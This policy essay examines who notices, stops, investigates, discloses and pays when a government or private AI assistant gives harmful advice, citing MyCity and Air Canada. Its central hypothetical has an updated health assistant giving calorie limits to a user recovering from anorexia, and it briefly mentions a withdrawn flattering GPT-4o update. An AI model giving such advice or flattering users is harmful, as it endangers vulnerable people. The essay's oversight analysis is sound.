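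A shop owner who relied on wrong advice from New York City's chatbot would have had trouble getting compensation. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. New York's small business commissioner said of the case at a panel the next month, "That can't happen to government." Legally, that was partly true, because American courts rarely hold a government to its employees' mistaken advice. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to restore six months of disability payments to a retired Navy worker who had lost them by following such advice.

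### One bad update, four operators

Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind a health assistant overnight. The new version is better at helping people reach the goals they state. A 19-year-old who has told the assistant that she is recovering from anorexia asks how to lose five pounds. The old version would have asked how her recovery was going, but the new one gives her a daily calorie limit. If the service holds 100,000 conversations an evening, one in 500 is like hers, and the model makes the same mistake in half of those, 100 people like her get dieting advice every night.

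Many people with eating disorders will be pleased with weight-loss advice because the illness makes them want to lose weight. They won't complain, and satisfaction scores may even rise. Maxwell recognized that Tessa's advice was harmful because she had recovered from an eating disorder and worked in the field. Reviewers who read 300 random conversations a day would find a bad one only about every third day, and might not recognize it, since the same advice is ordinary for other people. But 20 test conversations about eating disorders, run before the assistant is updated, would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault this common in such conversations. Any operator could run these tests if its contract let it delay an update.

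No one has recorded this exact incident with a government assistant, so what follows is inferred from how each kind of operator works. It assumes British rules for the public bodies and American law for the private firm.

A public corporation's editors check mainly for accuracy and fairness, and a recommended calorie limit can pass both checks and still harm a user with an eating disorder. Someone outside the corporation, perhaps an eating disorder charity, would probably notice the harm first. The chief executive could switch the assistant off without asking a minister. The corporation would investigate itself before a regulator did, and any fine would come out of the grant that pays for the service.

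At a health line, clinicians might learn of harmful advice when a patient showed it to them. A named clinical safety officer could withdraw the update that produced it, and the incident system would trigger an investigation. English providers also have a duty of candor, so they must tell patients when care has seriously harmed them, and apologize. Staff could phone the people affected if the service knew who they were. These safeguards could still miss a death, because anorexia can cause fatal heart failure months later, and a coroner who didn't know about the assistant would have no reason to ask for the conversation.

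A government department could act fastest, since a minister can order a service closed. But the minister may have launched the assistant and promised that it was safe, and so be reluctant to close it. Officials defended MyCity for a long time, even after reporters and auditors had documented its faults. In Britain, the ombudsman can examine a complaint about a department only if an MP refers it.

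A private firm may control the model itself and could restore the old version within minutes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. The firm also has email addresses for most of its users, but its lawyers might advise against writing to them because the message could help people sue. The companion chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide and children, so dieting advice to an adult may break none of them. An adult harmed by the advice could still sue for negligence, but if the case ended in a confidential settlement, other users would not learn what happened.

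| | Public corporation | Health line | Government department | Regulated private firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would notice | Outside charities, journalists, perhaps editors | Clinicians who see affected patients | Journalists and users | The firm's safety staff, users on social media |
| Who can stop it | Chief executive | Clinical safety officer | Minister or senior official | The firm, at once; a court, much later |
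| Who investigates | The corporation, then a regulator | The provider, then inspectors, the ombudsman or a coroner | The department, then public auditors or the ombudsman | The firm in private, then a state attorney general or a court |
| Who tells users | The corporation, by public notice | Clinicians, in person or by phone | The press office | The firm, if its lawyers agree |
| Who pays | The corporation, from its grant | The NHS, if a patient proves negligence | Taxpayers, if a court finds the department liable | The firm or its insurer |
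| Main gap | Safety records may count as journalism | A later death may not be linked to the assistant | The people who launched it decide whether to stop it | Nobody outside has to learn what happened |

All four operators would also struggle to get evidence from a supplier. Tessa's operator and its client disagreed about whether one had told the other about a major change, and a public body that rents a model could have the same dispute. The contract should give the body notice of changes and the right to refuse them. It should also require the supplier to keep each retired version for several years, give investigators access to it, and pay a share of any compensation.

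Keeping old versions of an assistant would ease the conflict between investigation and privacy. William Mead's death was entered in the NHS incident system after ten days, so a rule to preserve records from that moment would have preserved the recording of his mother's call. If nobody had reported the death, a 30-day limit would have erased the recording before the inquest that reopened the case six months later. An assistant's operator could delete conversations on schedule, preserve them when it learns of a death or a fault, and permanently keep the assistant's prompts and version history, which contain nothing about users. Even without the 19-year-old's conversation, an investigator could then put similar questions to the version she had used and see how often it gave a calorie limit.

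Compensation is harder, because she would have to prove that the advice caused her relapse, and eating disorders often return without such advice. Britain pays £120,000 to people severely disabled by certain vaccines. They do not have to prove negligence, but they must still show that the vaccine caused the disability. A fund for an assistant's users could accept a lower standard of proof if it offered treatment instead of cash. Anyone whose records showed dieting advice after the update could go straight to an eating disorder clinic, since getting treatment a few weeks sooner can matter more than a payment years later.
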